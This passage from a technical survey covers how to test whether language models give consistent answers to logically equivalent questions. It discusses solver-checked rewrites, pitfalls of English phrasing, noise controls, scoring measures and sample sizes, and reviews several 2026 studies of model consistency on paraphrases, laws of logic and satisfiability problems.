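4. Put both versions into words. In words, the new premise is that each person either isn't a citizen of Lawton Park or uses 98199. LGMT has a language model reword only the statements that changed, under instructions not to simplify or draw conclusions.
5. Check that the wording kept the logic. In LGMT, a second language model compares each changed formula with its sentence.
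6. Ask the model both questions in separate conversations.
7. Parse the answers. LGMT asks for a fixed format and sets aside replies it can't read. If a reply hits the length limit, it asks again with a higher one, because an unfinished answer isn't an inconsistent one.

For step 3, the tester gives the solver a formula that is true exactly when the two versions disagree. The formula is unsatisfiable if the versions are equivalent. If they aren't, the solver can supply a case where they differ. If the solver runs out of time, the tester should drop the pair or find another proof.

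When a user adds a rule to LGMT, Z3 checks it on five sample cases, and LGMT rejects the rule if any of them fails. Passing can't prove the rule correct in general. A rule that fails only on formulas with two quantifiers (a quantifier is an "every" or a "some") would be accepted if no sample had two. A law of propositional logic is easy to check completely by putting a single letter in place of each part and having the solver compare the two sides. If they are equivalent, they stay equivalent whatever formulas replace the letters. A programmer can still apply a correct law incorrectly, so the solver should check every finished pair too. This takes little time. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) used Z3 to compare formal versions of Texas traffic and wildlife rules, and every comparison took less than a second.

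### Checking the words against the formula

Step 5 is the weakest because no solver can check the English sentence. In one of LGMT's test cases, the conclusion "A large complex is southeast of Baku" is negated twice, and a model changes its answer from "true" to "false". If the wording had lost one of the two negations, "false" would have been correct.

Asking another language model to check is convenient but unreliable, at least with small models. In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) gave three small models 2,000 long sentences, each paired with a formula, and half the formulas contained one deliberate error. The best model accepted half of the faulty formulas, and a majority vote of the three accepted 73%. Larger models may do better, but a tester should measure this by planting errors.

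Clark and Katz's own method uses a hand-built grammar of English to list the possible meanings of a sentence as formulas, then uses Z3 to compare each with the intended formula. The method judged all 2,000 pairs correctly. But it covers only a limited range of English, and on one standard benchmark it gave no verdict for 22% of the correct translations.

Another check is round-trip translation. Amrollahi and colleagues have a language model turn a rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and the English into a second formula, then use Z3 to compare the two formulas. They warn that the formulas can agree and both be wrong about the original rule. A tester who starts from a formula can use a shorter version, giving the exact sentence from the test to a translator that hasn't seen the formula and having Z3 compare the result with the formula. This check misses an error only if the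 translator makes a matching one.

For pairs without formulas, *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) requires each text to entail the other, as judged by a model trained to recognise entailment. Both directions are needed because a rewrite that drops a condition may still follow from the original. The study also filters out rewrites that a language model scores as much less natural than the original, since the tested model might fail on them because of the odd phrasing rather than the logic.

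### Where English breaks the equivalence

Some laws of logic fail in English even when nobody has made a mistake in translation.

Double negation often changes a sentence's meaning when one of the negations is a prefix. "Mia is not unhappy" is weaker than "Mia is happy", because Mia might be neither happy nor unhappy. When there is a middle state like this, the tester should use a form like "it is not the case that Mia is not happy", which is clumsy but equivalent.

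Contraposition fails for conditionals like "If you are hungry, there is food in the fridge." The contrapositive is "If there is no food in the fridge, you are not hungry", which nobody would infer. The food is there whether you are hungry or not, and the speaker uses "if" only to indicate when the information might be useful. A test writer can screen out these conditionals by asking whether the speaker would still assert the second half if the first were false. If so, the sentence doesn't belong in a contraposition test.

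"All A are B" may or may not imply that some A exists. "All of Tom's children are asleep" suggests that Tom has children, but the usual formula, "for every $x$, if $x$ is a child of Tom's, $x$ is asleep", is also true if he has none. This difference undermines an example that Zhou and colleagues present as a typical model failure. One premise says that a text summarisation model "is trained with machine learning algorithms". Its formula says only that anything used to train the model is a machine learning algorithm, which is true even if nothing was used to train it. After LGMT replaced the meaningful words with labels such as "Pre5", all five premises began "For all x, if", while the conclusion said that a certain $x$ exists. The tested model changed its answer from "true" to "unknown", correctly objecting that the premises didn't guarantee that such an $x$ exists.

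Z3 couldn't have caught the error, because the error was already in the original formula. The study's audit of false reports would have missed it too, because the audit compared new formulas with new sentences. A tester should therefore also check the original sentence against its formula, and state in both versions that the things in question exist.

Putting a sentence in the passive voice can add a cause that wasn't in the original. Gu and Chen give the premises "If it is raining, then the ground is wet" and "It is raining", and reword the question "Is the ground wet?" as "Is the ground made wet?" The new question suggests that something wetted the ground, which isn't in the premises. Only a verb with an object has a true passive, and the rewrite must keep both the subject and the object, as when "Callisto orbits Jupiter" becomes "Jupiter is orbited by Callisto".

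Even a true passive can change the meaning of a sentence with two quantifiers. "Every student read a book" allows a different book for each student, while "A book was read by every student" suggests a single book. Clark and Katz cite audits in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate reading. The tester can remove the ambiguity by writing "the same book" or "possibly different books".

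Answers to negative questions are hard to parse. A "no" to "Is the ground not wet?" could mean that the ground is wet or that it isn't. Asking "Is this statement true or false: the ground is not wet?" avoids the problem.

### Controls

Even when a pair is valid, a model may answer the two versions differently for reasons unrelated to the rewrite. To measure this noise floor, the tester should ask the identical question again in a new conversation and count how often the answer changes. If answers change on 4% of repeats and differ on 10% of pairs, the rewrite accounts for about 6 of those 10 percentage points.

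Setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero is not a substitute for repeating tests. Cho and colleagues note that some models still vary at zero, and the reasoning models that Zhou and colleagues tested don't allow the setting. Repeating tests doesn't expose badly written pairs, however. When Cho and colleagues ran failing tests ten times, the test failed every time for 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad rewrite, compared with 21% of the real faults they had identified.

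Length and vocabulary need controls too. Multiplying out the statement about the bridge makes it longer, so a failure might be due to the extra words and not to the distributive law. To check, the tester can take the longer statement, "the bridge is closed and the ferry is open, or the bridge is closed and the tunnel is open", and swap its two halves. This gives a tier 1 pair whose statements have the same length and vocabulary. If the model fails on this pair just as often, the distributive law isn't the problem.

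LGMT keeps the original wording of sentences it doesn't transform, which prevents accidental changes of meaning, but the sentences it does transform end up in a different style. The original conclusion about Baku is in ordinary English, while the new one contains the phrase "x bears relation SoutheastOf to baku". A fair control would put the original formula into the same stilted English without changing its logic.

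A model that always answers "yes" will pass every equivalent pair, so a test also needs near-miss pairs, which look equivalent but aren't. Clark and Katz created 48,839 faulty formulas, each by making one change to a correct formula, such as adding a negation, reversing an "if … then" or swapping "every" and "some". Z3 confirmed that none was equivalent to its original.

Two statements that aren't equivalent can still have the same truth value in some situations, so the tester has to choose a situation where they differ. A solver can find one. For example, "the bridge is closed, and the ferry or the tunnel is open" and "the bridge is closed and the ferry is open, or the tunnel is open" differ when the bridge is open, the ferry is shut and the tunnel is open. If the question describes that situation, the right answers are "no" and "yes". When half the pairs are near misses like this, a model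 that always gives both statements the same answer gets the relation between them right in only half the pairs.

### Four measures

Suppose a tester writes five families of questions, each with a base question and two equivalent rewrites. Pairing the base with each rewrite gives ten pairs. A model answers as follows, where "?" means "cannot be determined":

| Family | Right answer | Base | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
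|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | ? | ? | ? | yes |

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | pairs whose answers don't stand in the required relation | 3 of 10, or 30% |
| Consistent accuracy | pairs with both answers right | 4 of 10, or 40% |
| Alike but wrong | pairs with matching wrong answers | 3 of 10, or 30% |
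| Family consistency | families with every version right | 1 of 5, or 20% |

The first three measures add up to 100%, because every pair falls under exactly one of them. The violation rate is the only measure that doesn't require an answer key, but it can't detect the mistakes in family 3, where the model gives the same wrong answer three times.

The model got 60% of the base questions right, 20 points above its consistent accuracy. Zhou and colleagues call this gap the hidden defect rate, which is the share of pairs where the base answer is right and the answer to the rewrite is wrong. It is lower than the violation rate here because in family 4 the base answer is wrong and the answer to the first rewrite is right.

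"Family consistency" is a misleading name for the measure Gu and Chen use, since the answers in family 3 never contradict each other and the family still fails. The score also depends on family size. A model that gets each version right 97% of the time, independently, would score 94% on families of two and 86% on families of five. Testers should therefore compare family consistency only between tests with the same number of versions per family.

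### Treating "cannot be determined"

"Cannot be determined" can mean either that the premises don't settle the question or that the model hasn't worked out the answer. The first is a claim about logic, and was the right answer about Tom, while the second is an abstention. A tester should offer them as separate choices, such as "the premises do not settle this" and "I have not worked this out".

The answer "the premises do not settle this" should count like any other, so giving it for one version and "yes" for the other is a violation. An abstention paired with a "yes" isn't a contradiction, so the tester should report the share of such pairs separately. The tester should still include them in the total when calculating consistent accuracy, so that a model can't improve its score by abstaining. The first three measures and this share then add up to 100%.

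The answer key needs the same care. With extra reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of Gu and Chen's 250 questions about "all" and "some", and they marked all 119 answers wrong. Marking these answers wrong is fair only if no expected answer depends on inferring from "all A are B" that some A exists.

### How many pairs each tier needs

Suppose the true violation rate is $p$ and the tester wants an estimate within $e$ of it, with 95% confidence. The usual formula for the number of pairs is

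$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{e^2}.$$

The worst case is $p = 0.5$. With $e = 0.05$, this gives 384.2, so each tier needs 385 pairs and all five need 1,925. Zhou and colleagues used the same minimum for each of their four groups of rules. Gu and Chen had 350 families, so their score of 60.3% had a margin of error of 5.1 points.

Tier 1 needs a margin narrower than 5 points, because a tester may want to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 3%. The margin shrinks when failures are rare, so at a true rate of 1%, 385 pairs give a margin of about 1 point. If none of the pairs fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.8%.

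Subtracting the noise floor adds uncertainty because the noise floor is also an estimate. If the tester measures the two rates on separate sets of questions, estimating their difference to within 5 points could take 769 pairs and 769 repeats.

The formula also assumes the pairs are independent, but pairs built from the same base question tend to fail together. In the extreme case, 385 pairs from 77 base questions would give the tester no more information than 77 pairs, and the margin would be 11 points. LGMT's benchmark has this problem because 2,673 of its 3,091 pairs come from fewer than 1,000 original cases. The safest approach is to use 385 different base questions in each tier.

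## How models do on paraphrases and one-step laws of logic

Language models contradict themselves even on pairs of questions that a person could recognize as equivalent in one step. They do so on under 2% to about half of pairs, depending on the model, the rewrite and the difficulty of the original question. Most of the evidence comes from four studies published in 2026, one on plain rewording and three on laws of logic.

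### Rewording a question

*Same Question, Different Answers* tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, each worded several ways. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, and automatic filters removed any that seemed to change the question's meaning.

Paraphrasing the questions hardly changed average scores, but it changed many individual answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right in the original wording and 38.4% when scored by its most common result across all the wordings of each question. The two results differed on 13.9% of the questions. Some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer, which doesn't affect the percentage right, and in the rest the gains offset the losses.

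The highest rate of conflicting answers, 47.6% of question sets, came from a small model (0.6 billion parameters) on school maths problems. GPT-4.1's rate on the same problems was 15.1%. Rates for whole sets are hard to interpret because a single stray answer or bad rewording is enough to make a set count as conflicting. People checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the two questions meant the same thing in 92% to 98% of them. If 4% of rewordings changed the question and each set had five, about 18% of sets would contain a bad one. Stricter checks left the conclusions unchanged, so bad rewordings probably don't explain most of the conflicts. Still, a rate per pair would be more informative.

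Among six Qwen 3 models, the larger ones gave more stable answers, and so did models that reasoned at length before answering.

### Laws of logic on easy questions

Gu and Chen used much easier questions, such as "Is it true that cats are mammals?", and rewrote each one in four ways. The table gives the percentage of families in which a model correctly answered both the base question and the rewritten one. The two GPT-5.4 models ran with extra reasoning switched off.

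| Rewrite | Families | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraposition | 290 | 98.6 | 95.9 | 92.8 | 93.8 | 72.4 |
| Double negation | 350 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 93.1 | 93.1 | 84.6 |
| Negated question | 350 | 99.1 | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 94.6 |
| Passive voice | 300 | 99.7 | 94.3 | 94.0 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| De Morgan's laws | 50 | 100 | 100 | 96.0 | 100 | 100 |
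| "All" and "some" | 60 | 90.0 | 83.1 | 93.3 | 91.7 | 90.0 |
| All five versions right | 350 | 96.9 | 89.4 | 86.9 | 86.6 | 60.3 |

The last row makes small failure rates look large because it counts whole families rather than pairs. GPT-5.4-mini failed about 163 of 1,400 pairs (12%), and about 134 of those failures were on contraposition and double negation. The best performer, OpenAI's o4-mini, failed about 21 pairs (1.5%). It is a reasoning model, which means it was trained to work through a problem before answering.

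Gu and Chen conclude that logical rewrites cause the inconsistency and surface rewording doesn't, but only their results for the OpenAI models support this. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as well on the passive voice as on contraposition and double negation. Every model did better on De Morgan's laws, which are logical rewrites, than on the passive voice, though only 50 families tested De Morgan's laws.

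The names of the rewrites are also imprecise. The "contrapositive" of the question about cats is "If someone claimed cats are not mammals, would that claim be incorrect?", which asks about a claim rather than swapping the halves of an if-statement. The "passive" version asks whether the statement is accurate, without using a passive verb. So the rows for contraposition and passive voice each mix several kinds of rewrite. Gu and Chen also didn't rerun the unchanged questions, so their results have no baseline for how often answers change when the question stays the same.

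### When more reasoning led to "cannot be determined"

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini have a setting for how much they reason before answering. At the high setting, GPT-5.4-mini got every version right in 85.4% of families, up from 60.3%. GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6% only because two large changes cancelled out. Its score rose from 50% to 94% of families on questions with stacked negations, but fell from 92% to 20% on the 50 families about "all" and "some".

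The fall came entirely from the answer "cannot be determined". GPT-5.4 gave that answer to 5 of the 250 questions without the extra reasoning and to 119 with it, when it got the other 131 right. Gu and Chen call this overcautious hedging. Another possibility is that the model didn't use the answer key's assumption that "all A are B" implies that some A exists. A model that reasons for longer is more likely to identify this missing premise.

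The answers partly fit this explanation. GPT-5.4 answered "cannot be determined" to 24 of the 50 base questions, so the rewrites can't be the only cause. It gave that answer to only 5 of the 50 contrapositive versions, and the contrapositive of an "all" statement is another "all" statement, which needn't raise any question of existence. But it gave that answer to 38 of the 50 doubly negated versions, 14 more than for the base questions. Double negation doesn't affect whether something exists, so this increase needs another explanation.

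Gu and Chen print none of the questions in this category, so ambiguity about existence is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for many of the 119 answers. A tester could check it by adding "there is at least one such thing" to the premises and asking again. The result matters because, without these 50 families, extra reasoning raises GPT-5.4 from 85.7% to 97.7%.

### Twenty rewrites on harder problems

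Zhou and colleagues tested six models on harder problems from existing research benchmarks, and the models got only 65% to 74% of the original problems right. The share of pairs on which a model gave different answers ranged from 20.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 29.4% for DeepSeek Reasoner, with o4-mini at 22.1% and GPT-5.2 at 26.8%.

The table gives the average for some of the 20 rewrites, with the tier each belongs to under the scheme proposed earlier.

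| Rewrite | Tier | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Put the premises in another order | 1 | 14.8% |
| Reorder the parts of an "and" or "or" statement | 1 | 18.9% |
| Rename people and things | 1 | 32.1% |
| Rename properties and relations | 1 | 34.0% |
| Change "if A then B" to "not A, or B" | 2 | 26.5% |
| Apply the distributive law | 2 | 29.7% |
| Cancel negations or move them inward | 2 | 32.3% |
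| Negate the conclusion twice | 2 | 33.4% |
| Add "or" and a falsehood to the conclusion | 2 | 37.5% |

The group averages were 33.8% for rewritten conclusions, 33.1% for renaming, 24.8% for rewrites of single formulas and 16.3% for changes to the set of premises. The groups ranked in much the same order for every model. Some of the less common laws have very little data. The laws for removing redundancy, which include absorption, had only 12 pairs.

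The rewrite with the worst result in the table, which adds "or" and a false sentence to the conclusion, may not be a fair test. In logic, this addition changes nothing. But Zhou and colleagues use false sentences such as "five times five equals one", and the task is to decide what follows from the premises, which contain no arithmetic. They mark "Tom is a citizen of Washington" as unknown because the premises don't give Seattle's location, so a model has some reason to leave out facts about multiplication too. If the original conclusion was false, a model that does this should change its answer to "unknown". The same problem affects the rewrite that adds "and" and a true sentence, where the rate was 30.4%. It doesn't affect double negation, which did about as badly, so something else must also contribute to the high rates for conclusions.

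### How much is noise

Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, assumed this removed random variation, and didn't measure a noise floor. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, this setting reduced the noise, but GPT-4o-mini still reversed 2.8% of its judgments on repeats and GPT-4.1-mini reversed 7.9%. On one of the 29 questions, GPT-4.1-mini reversed its judgment half the time.

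Reordering the premises changed the answer on 14.8% of pairs, as did adding an irrelevant premise, and repeating a premise changed it on 15.9%. These are the mildest rewrites, and asking the identical question again would presumably change fewer answers than any of them, so their rates give a rough upper limit on the noise. If noise accounts for at most 15 points, renaming adds at least 17, provided the problems in the two groups are about equally hard.

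Their audit of false alarms is also weaker than it sounds. GPT-5.4 screened a sample of 360 reported failures, and people examined only the 54 it flagged, finding that 5 were mistakes in the test. Nobody checked the wording of the other 306, so the false alarm rate in the sample is at least 1.4%.

### What prompting changes

Zhou and colleagues also tried four prompts: a plain question, a request to think step by step, worked examples, and the request combined with the examples. The results for DeepSeek Reasoner show why a tester shouldn't report only violation rates.

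| Prompt | Both right | Different answers | Alike but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 49.9% | 20.7% | 29.4% |
| Think step by step | 56.7% | 29.4% | 13.9% |
| Worked examples | 61.9% | 26.1% | 12.0% |
| Both | 69.8% | 20.5% | 9.8% |

Asking the model to think step by step made its answers less consistent but more often correct. With the plain question, it had often given the same wrong answer twice. The first and last prompts had almost the same violation rate, but the share of pairs the model got fully right was 20 percentage points higher with the last prompt.

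Asking models to think step by step also raised the violation rate for GPT-5.2, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek Chat, and made almost no difference for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and o4-mini. On Gu and Chen's easy questions, it raised GPT-5.4-mini's family score by only 1.4 points, while the high reasoning setting raised it by 25.

Another prompt, in *Same Question, Different Answers*, has a model write its own rewordings of a question before answering it. With this prompt, six of seven models got more SimpleQA questions right, but some also made many more errors. GPT-3.5 declined to answer far fewer questions, so its right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% and its wrong answers from 39.5% to 68.2%.

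### Rewriting every rule in a problem

Of the three logic studies, only *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* compares its results with reruns of the unchanged problems. In each problem, the model is given facts about a person and some rules, and must decide whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. In one, Aurora studies cinema, anyone who studies cinema appreciates film history, and anyone who appreciates film history or collects videodisks contributes to film preservation. The rewritten versions keep the facts but reword the rules by turning "if … then" into "not … or", adding a double negation, or applying De Morgan's laws. In a mixed version, one of these changes is chosen at random for each rule.

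OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B changed between 21.1% and 37.5% of their answers when given the mixed version, about 20 points more than on reruns. If the gap is that similar for all three, the noisiest model must change about 17% of its answers on reruns. Qwen3-Next-80B changed only 2.6%, so a tester can't use one model's noise floor for another.

These rates are for whole problems, not single laws. By the formula for chains, if a problem has two rewritten rules and each flips the answer 12% of the time, about 21% of answers will change.

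The rewrites make the problems harder. Accuracy fell by as much as 20 points between the original problems and the mixed version, so for the worst-affected model, changes from right to wrong must have exceeded changes from wrong to right by that amount. The study argues that the rewrites don't simply add difficulty, because o3's changes were nearly equal in both directions, with 12.5% of answers going from right to wrong and 10.8% from wrong to right. But those figures compare two rewritten versions with each other, so they don't show whether the rewrites are harder than the originals. The comparison is still evidence that rewording affects answers, because Qwen3-Next-80B gave different answers to 19.2% of those pairs, far above its noise.

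Some of the English is also ambiguous. One rewritten rule reads "It is not the case that Aurora collects videodisks or appreciates film history ...". The negation is meant to cover only the part before the comma, but it can also be read as covering all three things, including the one the question is about. A careful reader would reject that second reading because it contradicts the other premises, but the original wording didn't require this extra step.

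Listing equivalences in the prompt didn't help much. Accuracy on the mixed version rose from 67.7% to 70.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and fell from 66.9% to 66.1% for Qwen3-Next-80B.

### Training with decision diagrams

The same study proposes a way to make models more consistent, called LoGIST. It uses binary decision diagrams, the flow charts that come out the same for any two equivalent formulas if the letters are in the same order. The method has four steps:

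1. A program applies the rules to the people named in the problem, joins the facts and rules into one formula, and builds its diagram. It orders the letters by working backwards from the question.
2. A small neural network turns the diagram into a list of numbers. Its training pulls diagrams with the same shape towards similar lists and pushes different shapes apart, whatever the problems are about.
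3. A second small network converts this list into the form that the language model uses internally.
4. Extra connections in some of the language model's layers let it draw on the list while it reads the text, and further training adjusts the model to make use of it.

The study trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B on 1,500 problems whose rules were all in "if … then" form, then tested both models on the rewritten forms. With GRPO, a common training method that rewards correct final answers, Llama changed 37.1% of its answers on the mixed version without LoGIST and 16.6% with it. Its accuracy on that version rose from 62.7% to 66.8%. With ordinary training on worked solutions, the rate of changed answers fell less, from 19.0% to 15.8%.

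Consistency improved far more than accuracy did. If we ignore pairs with two different wrong answers, the published figures imply that Llama got both versions right on about 48% of problems before and 62% after, and gave the same wrong answer twice on about 15% before and 22% after. So most of the gain in consistency came from right answers, but some came from repeated mistakes, which a consistency test would not detect.

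With ordinary training, putting the diagram into the prompt as text left accuracy almost unchanged and raised the rate of changed answers from 19.0% to 21.3%. The method doesn't need perfect formulas. When Llama itself translated the problems into logic, only 74% of its translations had the right structure, but accuracy on the mixed version was still 65.6%.

When the formulas are exact, a program converts both versions into the same decision diagram before passing it to the language model. A test of such a system therefore measures the model and the program together. Decision diagrams can grow exponentially, so success on short problems about film history doesn't show that the method would work on the school's two rule books.

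### Why surface rewrites look safe in one study and risky in another

Gu and Chen found that the passive voice was almost harmless for OpenAI's models. Zhou and colleagues found that renaming was among the worst rewrites, although undoing it takes less work than applying any law of logic. The passive voice keeps the important words and renaming removes them, so these results don't directly contradict each other. But Zhou and colleagues also got one of their lowest rates when they kept the words and only reordered the premises.

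The studies conflict more seriously over double negation. The only model in both studies, o4-mini, failed 2% of Gu and Chen's double negations but changed its answer on 28% of pairs when Zhou and colleagues negated the conclusion twice.

The studies' different measures can't explain this gap. Gu and Chen count a pair as failed if either answer is wrong, which is stricter than counting disagreements. By that measure, o4-mini would have failed 44% of all the pairs from Zhou and colleagues, compared with 1.5% of Gu and Chen's.

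The difficulty of the questions probably explains much of this. o4-mini got 98.6% of Gu and Chen's base questions right and 69.4% of the harder ones, and a model that is nearly undecided may change its answer for small reasons. But difficulty doesn't explain all of it. When Zhou and colleagues gave o4-mini worked examples and asked it to think step by step, its accuracy on the original problems rose to 81.1%, while its violation rate stayed at 22%.

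The stilted English of the rewritten sentences may contribute too, but not equally for every kind of rewrite. Reordering the parts of a statement also required rewriting the sentence, and reordering changed only 18.9% of answers. Renaming affects more of the text, however, because the new symbol has to replace the old word in every sentence that used it.

Replacing words with abstract symbols also prevents a model from using what it knows about the words. This can expose a mistake in the original answer. A model that calls Tom a citizen of Washington because it knows where Seattle is will get the original wrong and the renamed version right. The replacement can also remove information, as in the problem about the text summarisation model, where the original sentence implied that a training algorithm existed but its formula didn't. In neither case do the answers differ because the model failed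 to see that renaming doesn't change the logic.

An experiment could separate these explanations by applying each rewrite to the other set of questions. It would replace the words in Gu and Chen's easy questions with symbols, put the harder problems into the passive voice while keeping their words, and rerun all the original questions. If o4-mini still got nearly all the easy questions right with symbols in them, abstraction alone wouldn't explain the failures on the hard ones.

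### Newer models

Newer models have replaced every model tested in the three logic studies. The autumn 2026 results that include current models are for other tasks.

*AlienBench* (2026) asked models to describe a creature from another planet and scored the novelty of the descriptions. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 4.26 with the standard prompt and 6.57 with one of five rewordings. GPT-6 Astra ranged from 2.13 to 5.07 across the prompts. Wording therefore still affects the newest models' responses, but a creative task has no single right answer, and the prompts weren't strictly equivalent, since one described the creature as having "evolved" on its planet.

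*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 questions about whom or what to protect in a difficult decision and found no reliable overall change in four models' choices. Many individual answers could still have changed, as GPT-4.1's did on SimpleQA while its average stayed stable.

A test that requires the answer to change gave worse results. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) added "not" to open questions that ask for a name, a sport or a letter. If the question becomes "Which planet is not the largest in the solar system?", the answer can no longer be Jupiter. Models changed their answers in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases, and open-source models changed them less often when they had been more confident in the original answer. A model that overlooks "not" could pass many tests of equivalent pairs, because its answers would stay the same however the tester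 changed the question.

### Short proofs and high failure rates

An equivalence with a short proof isn't necessarily easy for models. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, renaming, which is in tier 1, changed more answers than the distributive law, which is in tier 2 and can't be proved in orthologic. Contraposition and De Morgan's laws are in the same tier, and the same fast procedure accepts both, but GPT-5.4-mini got 100% of Gu and Chen's De Morgan pairs right and only 72.4% of their contrapositive ones.

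A tester therefore can't use the tiers to predict how often a model will fail, and shouldn't take a high failure rate as a sign that an equivalence takes a lot of work to recognise. The tiers are for judging whether a lack of computation could excuse a failure. A program can undo a renaming in little more time than it takes to read the text, so limited computation doesn't excuse a failure on a renamed pair. There may be other excuses, such as an ambiguous sentence, a missing statement that something exists, or ordinary noise, and the tester has to rule these out before counting the failure as a fault.

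## How models do on deeper reformulations

If models contradicted themselves mainly because they ran out of computation, they would fail more often on equivalences that take more work to prove. Most of the evidence comes from studies that test whether models can tell if a formula is satisfiable. Proving an equivalence means showing that a formula is unsatisfiable, so a model that misses unsatisfiable formulas will probably miss equivalences too. These studies mostly measure accuracy rather than contradictions, but several also rewrite the formulas, which shows how stable the answers are.

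### Long chains of easy steps

In 2-SAT, where every clause has two literals, a program can decide satisfiability in time proportional to the length of the formula. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, generated several families of 2-SAT problems, including unsatisfiable ones built around a loop of implications. Here is a loop with six clauses, worded as rules about doors:

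- Door 1 is closed or door 2 is closed.
- Door 2 is open or door 3 is open.
- Door 3 is closed or door 1 is closed.
- Door 1 is open or door 4 is open.
- Door 4 is closed or door 5 is closed.
- Door 5 is open or door 1 is open.

If door 1 is open, then door 2 is closed, so door 3 is open, so door 1 is closed. If door 1 is closed, then door 4 is open, so door 5 is closed, so door 1 is open. Either way there is a contradiction. A longer loop takes more steps, but its inference depth is still 1, because one supposition about one door is always enough.

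The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a model correctly answered that the rules couldn't all hold. Each figure comes from ten formulas, with six wordings per formula.

| Clauses | Qwen3-Next 80B | GPT-OSS 120B | OLMo-3 32B | QwQ 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 91.7 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 0 |
| 20 | 96.7 | 93.3 | 88.3 | 65.0 | 18.3 |
| 50 | 81.7 | 56.7 | 65.0 | 40.0 | 11.7 |
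| 100 | 76.7 | 40.0 | 51.7 | 45.0 | 20.0 |

Llama 3.3 called 88.3% of the unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable, so its low scores reflect a tendency to answer yes. The other four models did much worse as the problems grew, even though the depth stayed the same and a program's work grew only in proportion to the number of clauses. All of these problems belong in tier 3, so a quick procedure can solve the ones the models got wrong.

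A sixth model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, fell from 95% at 5 clauses to 0% at 50. The output limit cut off 30.5% of its answers across the study, which marked them wrong. As with LGMT, asking again with a higher limit would have been better.

Longer problems require a longer chain of reasoning and have more text to read. To separate these two effects, Es-sebbani and colleagues compared formulas of 75 clauses, the same formulas with 25 irrelevant clauses added, and formulas of 100 relevant clauses. They found no significant difference for the loops, but the table's models did about equally well at 75 and 100 clauses, so a difference was unlikely to show up in this comparison. In the satisfiable families, the irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy.

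Models often correctly labeled a formula satisfiable without giving an assignment that satisfied it. In one family of formulas with 100 clauses, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.3 both correctly labeled every formula satisfiable, but only 53.3% of GPT-OSS's assignments and 1.7% of Llama 3.3's worked.

The study also rewrote the problems in ways that didn't change the answer. Shuffling the clauses affected accuracy in all four families and improved it in one. Another test added a copy of a problem's 50 clauses with new names. A reasoner that noticed the copy could skip it, but the models rarely did, and these problems were about as hard for them as problems with 100 different clauses. Wording the clauses as rules about doors, room lighting, teams or party guests made little difference to average accuracy, though individual answers may have changed more than the averages.

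Rewriting each clause as a paragraph of a detective, spy or heist story cut accuracy by about 25 points. A language model wrote these paragraphs. To check them, a separate prompt was used to recover the clause from each paragraph, and a program compared the result with the original. This check is sensible, but long stories could still contain errors. If even 1% of clauses were wrong, about 40% of 50-clause stories would contain a mistake.

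### The same problem as a graph or a packing puzzle

A tester can reformulate a formula much more deeply by translating it into a different kind of problem with the same answer. Zhang and colleagues did this with the graph problem Vertex Cover and with the packing puzzle. When results were pooled across all their models, the verdicts on a formula and its translation matched on 75.3% of instances for Vertex Cover and 80.2% for the packing puzzle.

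These rates are less impressive than they look because the models are biased towards "satisfiable". A model that said "satisfiable" at random 90% of the time, whatever the question, would give the same answer to a question and its reformulation 82% of the time.

To catch this, Zhang and colleagues pair each unsatisfiable formula with a satisfiable one that differs by a single edit, such as flipping one literal or deleting one clause. Their measure, the accurate differentiation rate, is the share of pairs in which the model gets both formulas right. A model that always answers "satisfiable" gets 50% of the formulas right but has a rate of 0%. If a model correctly classifies every satisfiable formula and 60% of the unsatisfiable ones, its accuracy is 80% and its rate is 60%.

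With 25 variables, most models not trained to reason at length scored below 0.2. GPT-5 scored 0.79 on the formulas but only about 0.27 on the graphs made from them. So in at least 52 of every 100 pairs, GPT-5 got both formulas right and at least one graph wrong, which means that at least 52 of its 200 verdicts on graphs, or 26%, conflicted with its verdicts on the matching formulas. A model that called everything satisfiable would have had no conflicts, so ranking these models by agreement alone could put the best one near the bottom.

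When a tester asks about the formula and the graph in separate conversations, the model has no information that one came from the other. It can give matching verdicts only by solving both problems, making the same mistake twice or getting lucky. A conflict therefore means that one verdict is wrong, but it doesn't show that the model missed a relation it should have detected. To test that, the tester would have to show the model both problems and ask whether they must have the same answer.

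The translation may also make the problem harder to solve. A formula with 25 variables in this study had at least 88 clauses. If each clause becomes a triangle, as in the drawing described earlier, the graph has more than 260 corners. When the verdicts for a formula and its graph differed, the formula's verdict was right 73% of the time. It was right 53% of the time when it differed from the verdict for the packing puzzle, so translating to a packing puzzle seems to have reduced accuracy less.

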